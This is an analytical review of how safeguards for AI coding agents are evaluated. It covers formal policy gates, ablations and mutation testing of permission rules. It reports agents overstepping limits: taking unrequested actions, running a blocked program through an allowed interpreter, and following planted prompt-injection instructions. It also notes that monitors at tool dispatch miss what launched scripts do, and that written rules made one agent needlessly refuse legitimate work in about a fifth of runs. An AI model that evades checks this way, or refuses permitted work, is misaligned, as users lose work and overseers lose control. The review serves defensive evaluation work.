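A proof can establish that software enforces a policy, but not that the policy is good. Suppose a team's policy lets its agent delete any branch that has had no changes for 90 days. A gate proven to enforce this policy would still let the agent delete a branch that a customer's old version depends on.

For LEANGUARD, a model drafted the 45 rules used on τ²-bench from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them by hand. The proofs can't detect mistakes made at that stage. The largest of the five tested models also judged the runs, including its own. It flagged 6.5% of runs with LEANGUARD and feedback as breaking the written policy, compared with 9.7% of unguarded runs. When Sankar and colleagues audited the flagged runs, they found some errors by the judge and some requirements that the formal policy had left out, so 6.5% is only a rough guide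 to how often the formal rules miss a violation of the written policy.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them rested on the assumption that an honest author had written the policy correctly. None of the papers examined policies that were contradictory, accidentally too permissive, or made too broad because narrower rules took more work. Rashidi considers such errors at least as plausible a source of risk as failed enforcement, and says researchers have not yet measured them. The last claim may be slightly too strong, because the denylists that Chen and Lin collected already show policy writers failing to cover the operations they meant to forbid. A harness could enforce those lists exactly as written and still allow those operations.

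Refusing by default makes some of these mistakes easy to notice. In LEANGUARD's medical tests, the policy refused to register patients, and success on harmless tasks fell to 0.3%. A permission that is too broad doesn't cause a drop like this, so it is easier to miss.

A gate will also let through actions that nobody asked for if the policy permits them. Rashidi cites an experiment in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not spell out what was authorised, and in 0.0% when it did.

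Tools with unpredictable effects are a particular problem for coding agents. LEANGUARD stops any call whose effect it can't determine. In the DTap tests it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, almost half of them general shell commands. Coding agents do much of their work through the shell, so the same policy would block a large part of that work, and a looser policy would allow commands whose effects are unknown.

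An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. LEANGUARD allowed no record changes in any of the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded against it. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false bill or a manipulated diagnosis.

The proof also depends on information from outside the gate. *Agenra* (2026) describes another authorisation system with a core verified in Lean and lists what its users have to trust, including the behaviour of external tools and the judgement of human reviewers. The system can check that an approval exists and that the agent hasn't already used it, but not that the reviewer was right to give it.

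An agent can also bypass the check. *Kairos* notes that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tools can detect only the actions that an agent declares. If the agent starts a script, the monitor receives the request to run it but may not detect what the script does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore counts every process that runs on the agent's behalf as part of the agent, and requires isolation that prevents those processes from acting except through the check.

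Engineers have to build and test that isolation. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) acknowledges the objection that a proof about a gate shows only that the gate enforces its rules on whatever reaches it. It responds with a test that ran agent software from five frameworks on a restricted network where the gate was the only reachable destination. When a tool tried to connect directly to the outside world, the operating system blocked it. This is good evidence for network traffic in those set-ups, but it doesn't cover damage to files on the same machine. Timing also matters. Rashidi lists a flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

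## Comparing the agent with and without the safeguard

A proof about a gate does not show how much harm the agent would have done without it. Measuring that requires running the agent with the gate switched off. In this kind of experiment, called an ablation, engineers switch off one part of a system, leave the rest alone and measure what changes.

### The difference between two rates

Suppose a team wants to know whether an action classifier protects its remote branches. It gives the agent 200 clean-up tasks with the classifier on, then the same 200 with it off. The model, its instructions and its other permissions stay the same, and every run starts from a fresh copy of the repository so that damage can't carry over between runs. A model may act differently on each attempt, so the team repeats each task several times. It then counts the runs in which the agent deleted a branch it should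 have kept, and the runs in which it finished the task.

The safeguard's effect is *H*₀ − *H*₁, the harm rate without it minus the harm rate with it. If the agent wrongly deletes a branch in 12% of runs without the classifier and 3% with it, the classifier prevents nine wrongful deletions per 100 runs. The 3% alone wouldn't show that the classifier works, because a careful model might have deleted the wrong branch that rarely without it. The classifier might also have blocked so many commands that the agent got nothing done, so the team also has to measure useful work in both conditions.

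### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Auto mode uses a classifier in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios with instructions planted in material the agent would read. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting.

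| Agent | Attack success rate with no checks | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Automated review cut successful attacks on Codex from 137 to 42, a drop of 13.2 percentage points in the success rate. The review was clearly load-bearing in this test, though it still let a substantial number of attacks through.

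The Claude figures look better but are much weaker evidence that the safeguard works. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successful attacks in 2,160. The models ignored nearly every planted instruction on their own, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent, so a classifier that blocked nothing would have scored nearly as well.

Zero successes also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

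(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.42%. That is more than four times the average rate without auto mode, so the result for any one model is consistent with auto mode making no difference. Pooling the three models lowers the bound only to 0.14%. Lowering it below 0.09% would require more than 3,000 independent attempts.

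The attempts weren't independent, either. Ten runs of one scenario share the same task and the same planted text, so an attack that fails once will probably fail in most of the other nine. If all ten runs always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the bound would be about 4%. The actual bound lies between that and the figure for 720 independent runs. A standard approximation of the number of independent runs divides the total by 1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*, where *r* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is how strongly their outcomes agree, from 0 to 1. With *r* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%.

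The Codex result still holds after this correction. Even if each set of ten runs counts as one observation, a rough 95% interval for the drop is about 3 to 24 percentage points.

Anthropic paid for the test and used it to promote its own product over a competitor's, but some features of the design reduce the concern about bias. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios, and both products used the same browser connection. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, which, if it had any effect, should have made them harder for Claude models to resist. However, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, and the test covers the old one. Trajectory Labs also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. The announcement gives no task-completion rates for this test, so a reader can't tell whether the protection reduced task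 completion. Because the test compares automated review only with no checks at all, it can't show whether automated review is better than a person who reads the prompts.

### Nine safeguards in six harnesses

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader set of ablations, switching nine kinds of built-in safeguard on and off in up to six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2, so differences between harnesses come from the software around the model.

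The benchmark has 23 programming tasks. In each, the user makes a legitimate request, and the attack is in a file, tool description or outside service that the agent encounters. In one task, maintenance notes describe emptying a job queue as a necessary step in a repair. After each run, software checked the resulting files, databases and network records for specific harmful effects and specific pieces of finished work, so the results don't depend on the agent's own account. Zhu and colleagues ran every combination of task, harness and setting ten times, for 2,500 runs in total.

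The percentages below are shares of these checks, averaged over the harnesses in which the researchers could test both settings.

| Safeguard | Harmful effects, off → on | Useful work, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second model | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
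| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Distrust of the project's own settings | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Most of these safeguards were load-bearing on average, but the averages can hide large differences between products. For limits on file locations, the average of 46.9% is not close to the result for either Codex or Claude Code. With the same model and tasks, the limits cut the rate of harmful effects in Codex from 100% to zero, while the rate in Claude Code was 97.5% with or without them. The limits were therefore load-bearing in Codex but decorative in Claude Code. One plausible reason is that Codex's limit is an operating-system sandbox, which also covers the helper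 scripts that these attacks relied on.

The denylist reduced harmful effects on only one of the two tasks, from 83% to 2.5%. On the other task, no attack succeeded in any run, even with the denylist off. A test of only that second task with the denylist on would have produced a perfect score, but the denylist would not have caused it.

Read-only mode shows why the difference between the rates is more informative than their ratio. It removed nine-tenths of the harmful effects, but there were only ten in 120 checks without it. It also reduced the share of useful work by 34 percentage points, nearly all because the tasks required changes that the mode forbids. Network isolation prevented far more harm, but it also blocked downloads that the tasks needed. In one task, installing a required package triggered the attack, so simply blocking the network could not have stopped the attack without also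 stopping the installation.

A safeguard can also prevent harm by stopping the agent from working at all. When Zhu and colleagues marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs, so it caused no harm but did none of the work. In the other four harnesses, distrusting the project's settings reduced harmful effects from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the agents still finished every part of the work. Blocking an attack sometimes improved the work, too. Reports containing secret signing keys failed the checks, and with the denylist on, some agents no longer copied those keys into their reports.

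Half of the harmful effects still occurred when a command allowlist limited what the agent could run. In one run, Qwen Code's harness rejected a malicious checking program, and the agent then ran the same program through a language interpreter that was on the list. The list was in force, but it didn't control every way of running a program. In another run with the same settings, the agent finished the task without the program, so the task didn't require it.

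The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because each safeguard faced only two to four tasks and the checks within a run aren't independent. The change for the prompt-injection filter was two checks in 60, well within chance. A second model stood in for the human approver, and a person might decide differently. The effect of every safeguard also depends on GLM-5.2, which followed many of the planted instructions. The same safeguards would have less to stop with a model that resisted those instructions, as happened with the Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test.

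### Actions the agent never proposed

As models get better at ignoring planted instructions, ablations that count successful attacks become less informative. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) report this problem with AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on agents. Its standard attack never succeeded against their agent even with no defence, so a success rate of zero with a defence would not have shown that the defence worked.

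Ajar measures which calls each safeguard would permit, whether or not the agent makes them. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which requires one change to one standing payment. A planted instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to an attacker. If the agent ignores the instruction, an ordinary test records a success, although the safeguard might have approved the redirected payment. Ajar presents that call directly to the safeguard, along with many others that the task doesn't need, and records which ones the safeguard allows.

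From 97 harmless tasks, the software generated 3,551 different calls and offered them at various points in the tasks, for 10,471 tests. Each unneeded call has a weight *w* that depends on whether its effects are reversible and whom they affect. Reading the wrong file has a weight of 1, while an irreversible payment to a stranger has a weight of 27. The main score, called over-privilege leakage, is

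leakage = (total *w* of the unneeded calls allowed) / (total *w* of all unneeded calls offered).

A safeguard that allows everything scores 1 and one that refuses everything scores 0. An allowlist that names the right tools for each task but accepts any arguments scores 0.36. Because a safeguard could get a perfect score by refusing everything, Sharma and colleagues also ran an ordinary ablation on the harmless tasks to see how many the agent could still complete. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 makes each safeguard's decisions.

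| Safeguard | How it decides | Leakage | Tasks completed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model predicts whether the user would permit the call | 0.081 | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each piece of data came from | 0.090 | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes rules for the task and updates them as it proceeds | 0.103 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | A model writes rules once, before the task starts | 0.111 | 85.6% → 50.5% |
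| Claude Code's auto mode | A classifier judges each call | 0.301 | 92.4% → 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of privilege open, but AC4A lowers the agent's task completion rate by 35 percentage points, while Progent doesn't lower it at all. A buyer who compared only how much they block would miss this difference.

Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, not every action a task doesn't need. Its leakage is 0.30, but rises to 0.54 if every unneeded call counts equally, because many of the calls it allowed were harmless. It also refused at most 2.5% of legitimate calls, while the other four refused between 5% and 32%. Still, auto mode would have allowed every call needed for 74 of the 581 attacks on which the researchers could score it, compared with 25 of 609 for Permission Assistant.

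Leakage indicates how much would depend on the model's good behaviour if a new attack or a new model proposed the unneeded calls. It can't show that a safeguard is load-bearing, because a permission that no agent uses does no harm. The measure also depends heavily on the researchers' own rules about what a task needs, and AgentDojo's built-in checks confirmed only 27% of the labels.

Small differences in the table mean little. AC4A scored between 0.096 and 0.136 in three runs on identical inputs, a wider range than the spread of scores among the first four safeguards. Sharma and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, because one mistake in a task's rules can affect every call tested on that task. By that method, auto mode scores clearly higher than the other four safeguards, but the order of those four is uncertain.

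### Written rules

Written rules may be decorative, because an agent can ignore them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, used ablation to test 15 rules they had condensed from 461 records of coding agents misbehaving. One rule tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless the task calls for it. The agent, Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, loaded the rules relevant to each instruction. Nothing enforced the rules, and the agent had the same tools and permissions with and without them.

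The test used 100 new tasks, each with one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a command that didn't exist. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Runs that needlessly refused or dropped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
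| Runs that did everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

With the written rules in place, abnormal behaviour fell by 42.3 percentage points (95% interval 33.0 to 51.7, accounting for repeated runs). Legitimate work also fell, though that could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Needless refusals rose by more than chance would explain. The written rules were load-bearing here, but they made the agent overcautious in about a fifth of its runs.

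Three reviewers also judged how the rules affected each of the 300 guarded runs. They found that the rules improved safety in 129 runs, had no effect in 139 and had adverse effects in 32. Of those 32 runs, 25 only lost work, while seven involved new unsafe behaviour. Some legitimate work was also lost in 29 of the 129 runs where safety improved.

This breakdown is weaker evidence than the difference in rates. The agent behaves differently from run to run, so nobody can know what it would have done in a particular guarded run without the rules. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules, because the rules appeared in the records they read, and reviewers who expected the rules to help may have judged those runs more leniently. The three reviewers agreed closely about the effects (Fleiss's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could agree and still be biased if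 they all had the same expectation. Leniency probably can't explain a fall of 42 points, though it could easily change a count as small as seven.

The size of the benefit may not carry over to ordinary work. Every task contained a trap, and Dai and Wang derived the rules from failures on tasks of the same design. "Abnormal" behaviour also included making unsupported claims in a report, which is less serious than deleting a branch.

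### Switching off several layers at once

An ablation can credit a safeguard with an effect only if nothing else changed. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an assistant that operates a company's customer-management software. It can act only through typed contracts, which are definitions of each permitted action that specify the information it needs and who may use it. Three layers of protection surround the contracts:

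- a filter that hides actions the user isn't authorised to take
- a validation step that rejects incomplete or invalid requests
- a confirmation step that asks a person to approve sensitive work.

The researchers ran 25 scenarios once with all three layers on and once with all three off. With the layers on, the assistant completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With them off, it completed 17 and twice changed or added to the wrong customer's records. The difference in unsafe outcomes is weak evidence with so few runs, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

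Sohail and Haider argue that only the confirmation step or the request for clarification when several customers share a name could have caught the two mistakes. This is reasonable, because the user was allowed to edit both customers and the requests were otherwise valid. But the experiment removed both protections together, so even a much larger gap wouldn't have shown which one mattered or whether either would have been enough alone.

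The permission filter, by contrast, was redundant as a protection against harm in these scenarios, although it did give users a clearer explanation. With it off, the assistant sent three unauthorised requests to the company's server, which refused all three, so the assistant made no unauthorised changes. Sohail and Haider nevertheless say they confirmed their hypothesis that disabling each layer increases the failures it targets. Testing that hypothesis requires switching the layers off one at a time, which they had planned to do but left for future work.

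Removing one layer at a time would still miss overlaps, such as a classifier and a server rule that both protect the same branch. A complete experiment tests every combination of layers. Three layers have 2³ = 8 combinations, and Sohail and Haider ran two of them. Running all 25 scenarios under all eight would take 200 runs, far fewer than the 2,500 in HarnessSecurity-Bench. Each added layer doubles the number of combinations, so a product with ten layers would need 1,024, and its developers would have to choose which overlaps to test.

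The Trajectory Labs comparison has a milder form of the same problem. Auto mode scans incoming text for planted instructions and also judges actions, and the test switched on both functions together. In Codex, Full Access mode removes both the sandbox and the reviewing agent, so each may have contributed to the fall from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Sharma and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching off only the step in which Progent tightens its rules as a task proceeds. Leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161, while the share of needed calls that Progent allowed barely changed (90% with the step and 89% without). Removing the step caused the rise in leakage, because the model, the prompt and the enforcement code were the same in both versions.

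### Attempts and completed harm

Blocked actions are easy to collect as evidence because a safeguard's log records them, with no need to run the agent without the safeguard. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied how attempts differ from completed harm. They tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one setting the software blocked forbidden transfers, in another it recorded them but let them through, and in a third the models had no tools and could only answer in text.

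When a request required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the blocking setting and completed a forbidden transfer in 41% of cases in the permissive setting. Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. This doesn't follow, because nothing was blocked in the permissive setting, so the 41% can't be what remained after blocking. Taken at face value, the figures give a harm rate of 41% without the block (*H*₀) and 0 with it (*H*₁), since the blocking software was designed to catch every violation. The block would then have prevented harm in 41% of cases, half the 82% suggested by counting attempts.

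The gap between attempts and completed harm may come from dividing by the wrong number of runs. The study used 50 runs for each model, type of request and setting, but gives 100 as the number of cases behind this comparison. If Llama broke the rules in 41 of 50 runs in each setting, dividing by 50 gives 82% and dividing by 100 gives 41%. *H*₀ would then be 82%, and the rates of attempts and completed harm would match.

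The study is more convincing on the difference between what models write and what they do. Llama never recommended breaking the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them or tried to in up to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request. (According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the results show Mistral giving rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases.) A company that tests only what its model writes may therefore badly underestimate what the model will attempt as an agent, though the gap may be smaller in newer models.

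A blocked attempt is evidence that the model tried a forbidden action and the safeguard stopped it. It isn't evidence that harm would otherwise have followed, as the three requests refused by the customer-management server show. Retries after a refusal can also inflate the count of blocked attempts. The attempts are more useful as a warning about the model, because an agent that keeps attempting forbidden transfers will probably complete some of them if it finds a route to the account that the block doesn't cover.

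## Mutation testing: whether the tests would notice a missing safeguard

An ablation measures what an agent does without a safeguard, while mutation testing checks whether automated tests would detect that the safeguard is missing. A tester removes the safeguard on purpose, runs the tests and sees whether any fail. Many teams rely on these tests to alert them when a safeguard disappears by accident, which can happen when somebody tidies a settings file or an update changes how the harness reads its rules.

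### Killed, surviving and equivalent mutants

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a student paper in 1971, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) made the case for it to working programmers. A mutant is a copy of a program with one deliberate fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. The tester runs the program's existing tests on the mutant. The tests kill the mutant if at least one test that passes on the original fails on the mutant; otherwise, the mutant survives.

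Suppose a harness lets an agent delete a remote branch only if the developer has named that branch. One test asks the agent to list the branches, and another asks it to delete a branch by name. A mutant of the harness with this rule removed passes both tests, so it survives. A third test could ask the agent to "clean up old branches" and fail if any remote branch disappears. This test would kill the mutant, but only if the agent tries to delete something.

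Some mutants survive because the fault has no effect. If the server already refuses every deletion the agent attempts, removing the harness's rule makes no difference to any branch, and no test that looks at the branches can detect the change. Testers call such a mutant equivalent to the original and leave it out of the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

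If two of 20 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 12 of the rest, the score is 12/18, or 67%.

In ordinary software, equivalent mutants are a nuisance because no program can identify all of them. They deserve a closer look when the planted fault is a missing safeguard, because a safeguard that can be deleted without changing anything the agent does is either decorative or a duplicate of another one. A surviving mutant may therefore mean that the tests have a gap or that the safeguard had no effect, and an ablation can help determine which.

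### Planted faults and real ones

Real bugs are often more complicated than a changed sign, so mutation testing depends on two assumptions. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a competent programmer's incorrect program is still close to a correct one. DeMillo and colleagues proposed the second assumption, the coupling effect: tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

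Both assumptions have some support. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants are similar to real faults, whereas faults that people plant by hand seem harder to detect. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), the larger study, isolated 357 bugs that developers had fixed in the histories of five Java programs and assembled 480 pairs of test suites for them. The suites in each pair differed by a single test, which exposed the bug. If the suite with that test also killed more mutants, the mutants were a reasonable stand-in for the bug.

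Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. This correlation was stronger than the one for statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and it held independently of coverage. But only 73% of the real faults were coupled to the mutants that Just and colleagues generated. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among mutants. A high mutation score is therefore a good sign, but about one in six real faults is of a kind that it doesn't reflect.

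Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied mutation testing to the rules that determine which users may reach which data. These rules are closer to an agent's safeguards than ordinary code is. One of their mutations flips a rule from "deny" to "permit" or the reverse. In their example, a digital archive's policy has one rule that denies a document to three named accounts and another that permits everyone else. Flipping each rule in turn gives two mutants. A test is a request for access, and it kills a mutant if the mutant's answer differs from the original's. They also note that a typing error can do as much damage as a mistake in logic. If somebody misspells the document's name, the rule no longer applies to it, and people who should be refused may get in.

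Such a policy is easy to test because the tester can send it any request and always gets the same answer to the same request. With an agent, the tester can only write a prompt, and the agent then decides whether to attempt the forbidden action. If it doesn't, the test passes with or without the rule. The agent may also behave differently on the next run. (Sharma and colleagues avoided both problems in *Ajar* by presenting calls directly to the safeguard.)

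### Ten workflows and 1,084 mutants

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) measured how often ordinary tests of agents detect a planted fault. In a multi-agent workflow, several agents share a job and hand the conversation to one another, and each has its own instructions and tools. The researchers planted fourteen kinds of fault in ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for writing agents. Together, the workflows had 49 agents, 47 tools and 248 restrictions, each of which bars one agent from one tool.

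| Part of the workflow | Planted faults | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove, redirect, reverse or add a handoff between agents | 292 |
| Tools | Take a tool away from an agent, give the agent a different tool instead, make a tool fail, or rename a tool | 345 |
| Restrictions | Delete a restriction, turn a restriction into a permission, or turn a permission into a restriction | 315 |
| Agents | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or erase an agent's instructions | 132 |

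They compared four test suites, which differ only in the parts of the workflow they exercise:

- The developer suite imitates the quick checks a programmer might write. It covers the agents within two handoffs of the starting point and the tools those agents may use.
- The task-success suite has one test that reaches each agent and one that makes the agent use a permitted tool.
- The random suite is a 10% sample of all the possible tests.
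- The reference suite contains all 403 possible tests, including one for every restriction, which prompts the agent to use the forbidden tool.

A mutant can count as killed under three criteria. Under the structural criterion, it is killed if the agents use different tools, make different handoffs or run into different restrictions than in the original workflow. The outcome criterion also counts differences in the order of the steps and in whether the agent completes the task or says it can't. Under the safety criterion, a mutant is killed only if a tool call goes through that the original workflow forbids.

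Because agents vary from run to run, each test ran three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A test killed the mutant only if at least two of the mutant's three runs differed from the original's usual behavior. The whole study took 29,601 runs.

### A worked example

One of the ten workflows handles customer service for an airline. A triage agent passes each message to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. The workflow has two tools, one for looking up answers and one for changing a seat, and each specialist may use one of them. Four restrictions bar the triage agent from both tools and each specialist from the other's tool. The fourteen kinds of fault produce 35 mutants of this workflow, ten of which alter a permission or restriction directly.

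Suppose a test submits a customer's question about how many bags a passenger may bring. If a mutant lacks the handoff from the triage agent to the question-answering agent, the customer gets no answer and the test fails.

Another mutant turns a restriction into a permission, so the question-answering agent, which should only look things up, is now allowed to change seats on bookings. The test that asks about bags still passes because the agent still answers correctly. In the study, the agent with this permission only sometimes used the seat tool unprompted. The reference suite includes a test that asks the agent to change a seat.

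A third mutant deletes the same restriction without adding a permission. This fault is much milder in the study's software, because an agent still cannot call a tool it has no permission to use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran 126 mutants with a deleted restriction, and none counted as letting a forbidden call through. Of the 126 mutants that turned a restriction into a permission, 116 counted as letting one through.

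### What the tests noticed

| Test suite | Structural faults noticed (of 983) | Outcome faults noticed (of 1,010) | Forbidden calls noticed (of 177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task-success | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even the best ordinary suite missed 78 of the 177 faults that let a forbidden call through. Of the 177, 116 turned a restriction into a permission, and the other 61 gave an agent a tool it was supposed to be barred from. A team with this suite could lose a restriction and still see every test pass, and an auditor who accepted the test report as evidence could miss the loss too.

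The results for changes to permissions and restrictions, judged by the outcome criterion, show why.

| Planted fault | Developer | Task-success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission removed | 100% | 85% | 71% |
| Permission turned into a restriction | 97% | 65% | 62% |
| Restriction turned into a permission | 62% | 57% | 49% |
| Restriction deleted | 28% | 20% | 19% |

A test of task success fails if an agent loses a tool it needs, but can still pass if the agent loses a restriction, because the agent can do everything it could do before. Saltzer and Schroeder advise refusing by default because of this same difference.

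The very low figures for deleted restrictions are less alarming than they look. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute them to the agent seldom using the new ability that the deletion gives it. This conflicts with their own description of the tool as uncallable, which better fits the absence of forbidden calls. The deleted restriction was probably only a backup, because the lack of a permission was enough to block the call. In a harness that allows anything not on a denylist, the same deletion would allow the forbidden action, and the tests might be just as unlikely to detect the deletion. For the workflows in this study, 55.9% is the more useful measure of danger.

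### How far to trust the scores

The reference suite's score is perfect by definition, because a mutant was counted only if some relevant test could detect it, and the reference suite contains all the tests. Under the structural criterion, this rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some were probably equivalent to the original, while others may have had faults that none of the 403 tests could reveal. The reference suite is also much larger than the others, so part of the gap in scores is due to the number of tests. In the airline workflow, it has 13 tests, compared with five in the task-success suite and about one in the random suite.

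The three ordinary suites are simple stand-ins for real practice, since the researchers didn't collect any team's actual tests. A developer who knows that one agent must never change bookings might well write a test for that rule, and a single such test could catch what the stand-ins missed. All the workflows came from one toolkit, and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the test prompts and ran the agents.

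Ordinary test suites detect a missing restriction only when the agent happens to use the forbidden tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never did so unprompted, these suites would score zero under the safety criterion. A team that upgrades to a more careful model may therefore be less likely to find out that a restriction is missing, and may learn of it only when an attacker or an unusual request leads the model to use the tool.

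The majority vote also distorts the scores, in opposite directions for different criteria. Suppose that on some test the original workflow departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, just by chance. The probability that at least two of three runs depart from it is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10.

That test would then have a 10% chance of "killing" a mutant with no effect, and if ten such tests are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one would kill it. The paper doesn't report how often an unchanged workflow would fail this comparison with itself, which would be the natural control. False kills may help explain why a random tenth of the tests detected nearly half of the structural faults.

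False kills of this kind can't occur under the safety criterion, because the original workflow always blocks the forbidden call. A single forbidden call that goes through therefore proves that the restriction is gone, and the two-of-three vote discards good evidence. If a mutant makes the forbidden call in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing it in at least two of three runs is only 22%, while the chance of seeing it at least once is 66%. A team that counted any such call as a failure would catch more of these mutants with the same tests.

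A mutation score measures how well the tests detect a missing safeguard, not how well the safeguard works. In the original workflows the software intercepts every restricted call, so the 55.9% score doesn't mean that the restrictions fail 44% of the time. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the restrictions are load-bearing, because the agents might never attempt a forbidden call in ordinary use.

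### Faults in an agent's instructions

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool with a stricter rule for counting kills. Under one of its criteria, a mutant counts as killed if its pass rate differs from the original's by a minimum amount and by more than chance would explain. This deals with false kills but requires many more runs. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes roughly 100 runs per scenario, whereas Kahani and Bagherzadeh used three.

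AgentAssay makes twelve kinds of change to an agent's prompt, tools, model or context, such as dropping an instruction or swapping the model, but none of them removes a permission rule. The published experiments cover 7,605 runs but report no mutation scores, and tests with deliberately planted faults were still in preparation. Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has confirmed the coupling effect for agents on a large scale. Until somebody does, the evidence from Java bugs supports mutation scores for agents only indirectly.

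*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) reports mutation scores for faults in an agent's written instructions. One model writes tests from a specification, and a second revises the agent's prompt until it passes them. A third model, which never sees the tests, then rewrites the finished prompt to introduce a planned fault. The fault might let a customer-service agent skip the identity check or cancel an order without confirmation. Before the tests run, a separate probe checks that the fault changes the agent's behaviour. If it doesn't after five attempts, the score excludes that version of the prompt.

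Of the planned faults, 87% took effect. The tests detected between 86% and 100% of the resulting mutants for the first versions of four agents, and all of them for the second versions. Each agent had only six or seven planned faults, so 86% means that one mutant survived. The surviving mutants showed that the tests sometimes failed to detect when a data-analysis agent invented numbers, and that they failed to detect when an on-call engineering assistant stopped consulting its written procedures.

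These scores are much higher than those in the airline study, probably because the tests cover every branch of the agent's policy, including what it must refuse. But the specification that the first model used to write the tests also lists the planned faults, which may have inflated the scores. The scores also cover only the 18 of 24 runs that produced a working agent.

The score leaves out the 13% of faults that never took effect, but they deserve attention. If an agent still performs the identity check after its prompt is rewritten to let it skip the check, something else is preventing the lapse, perhaps the model's own caution. The original instruction may then have been decorative for that model. Rehan concedes that excluding these faults may make the tests look better than they are, since some could reflect real blind spots.

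### Damaging the work instead of the safeguard

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, reverse the procedure. In their system, an agent's task counts as finished only when a separate program, the checker, accepts the result. They damage the work instead of the checker, then see whether the checker still accepts it. The share of damaged work it accepts is its false-negative rate, so this test does measure the safeguard itself.

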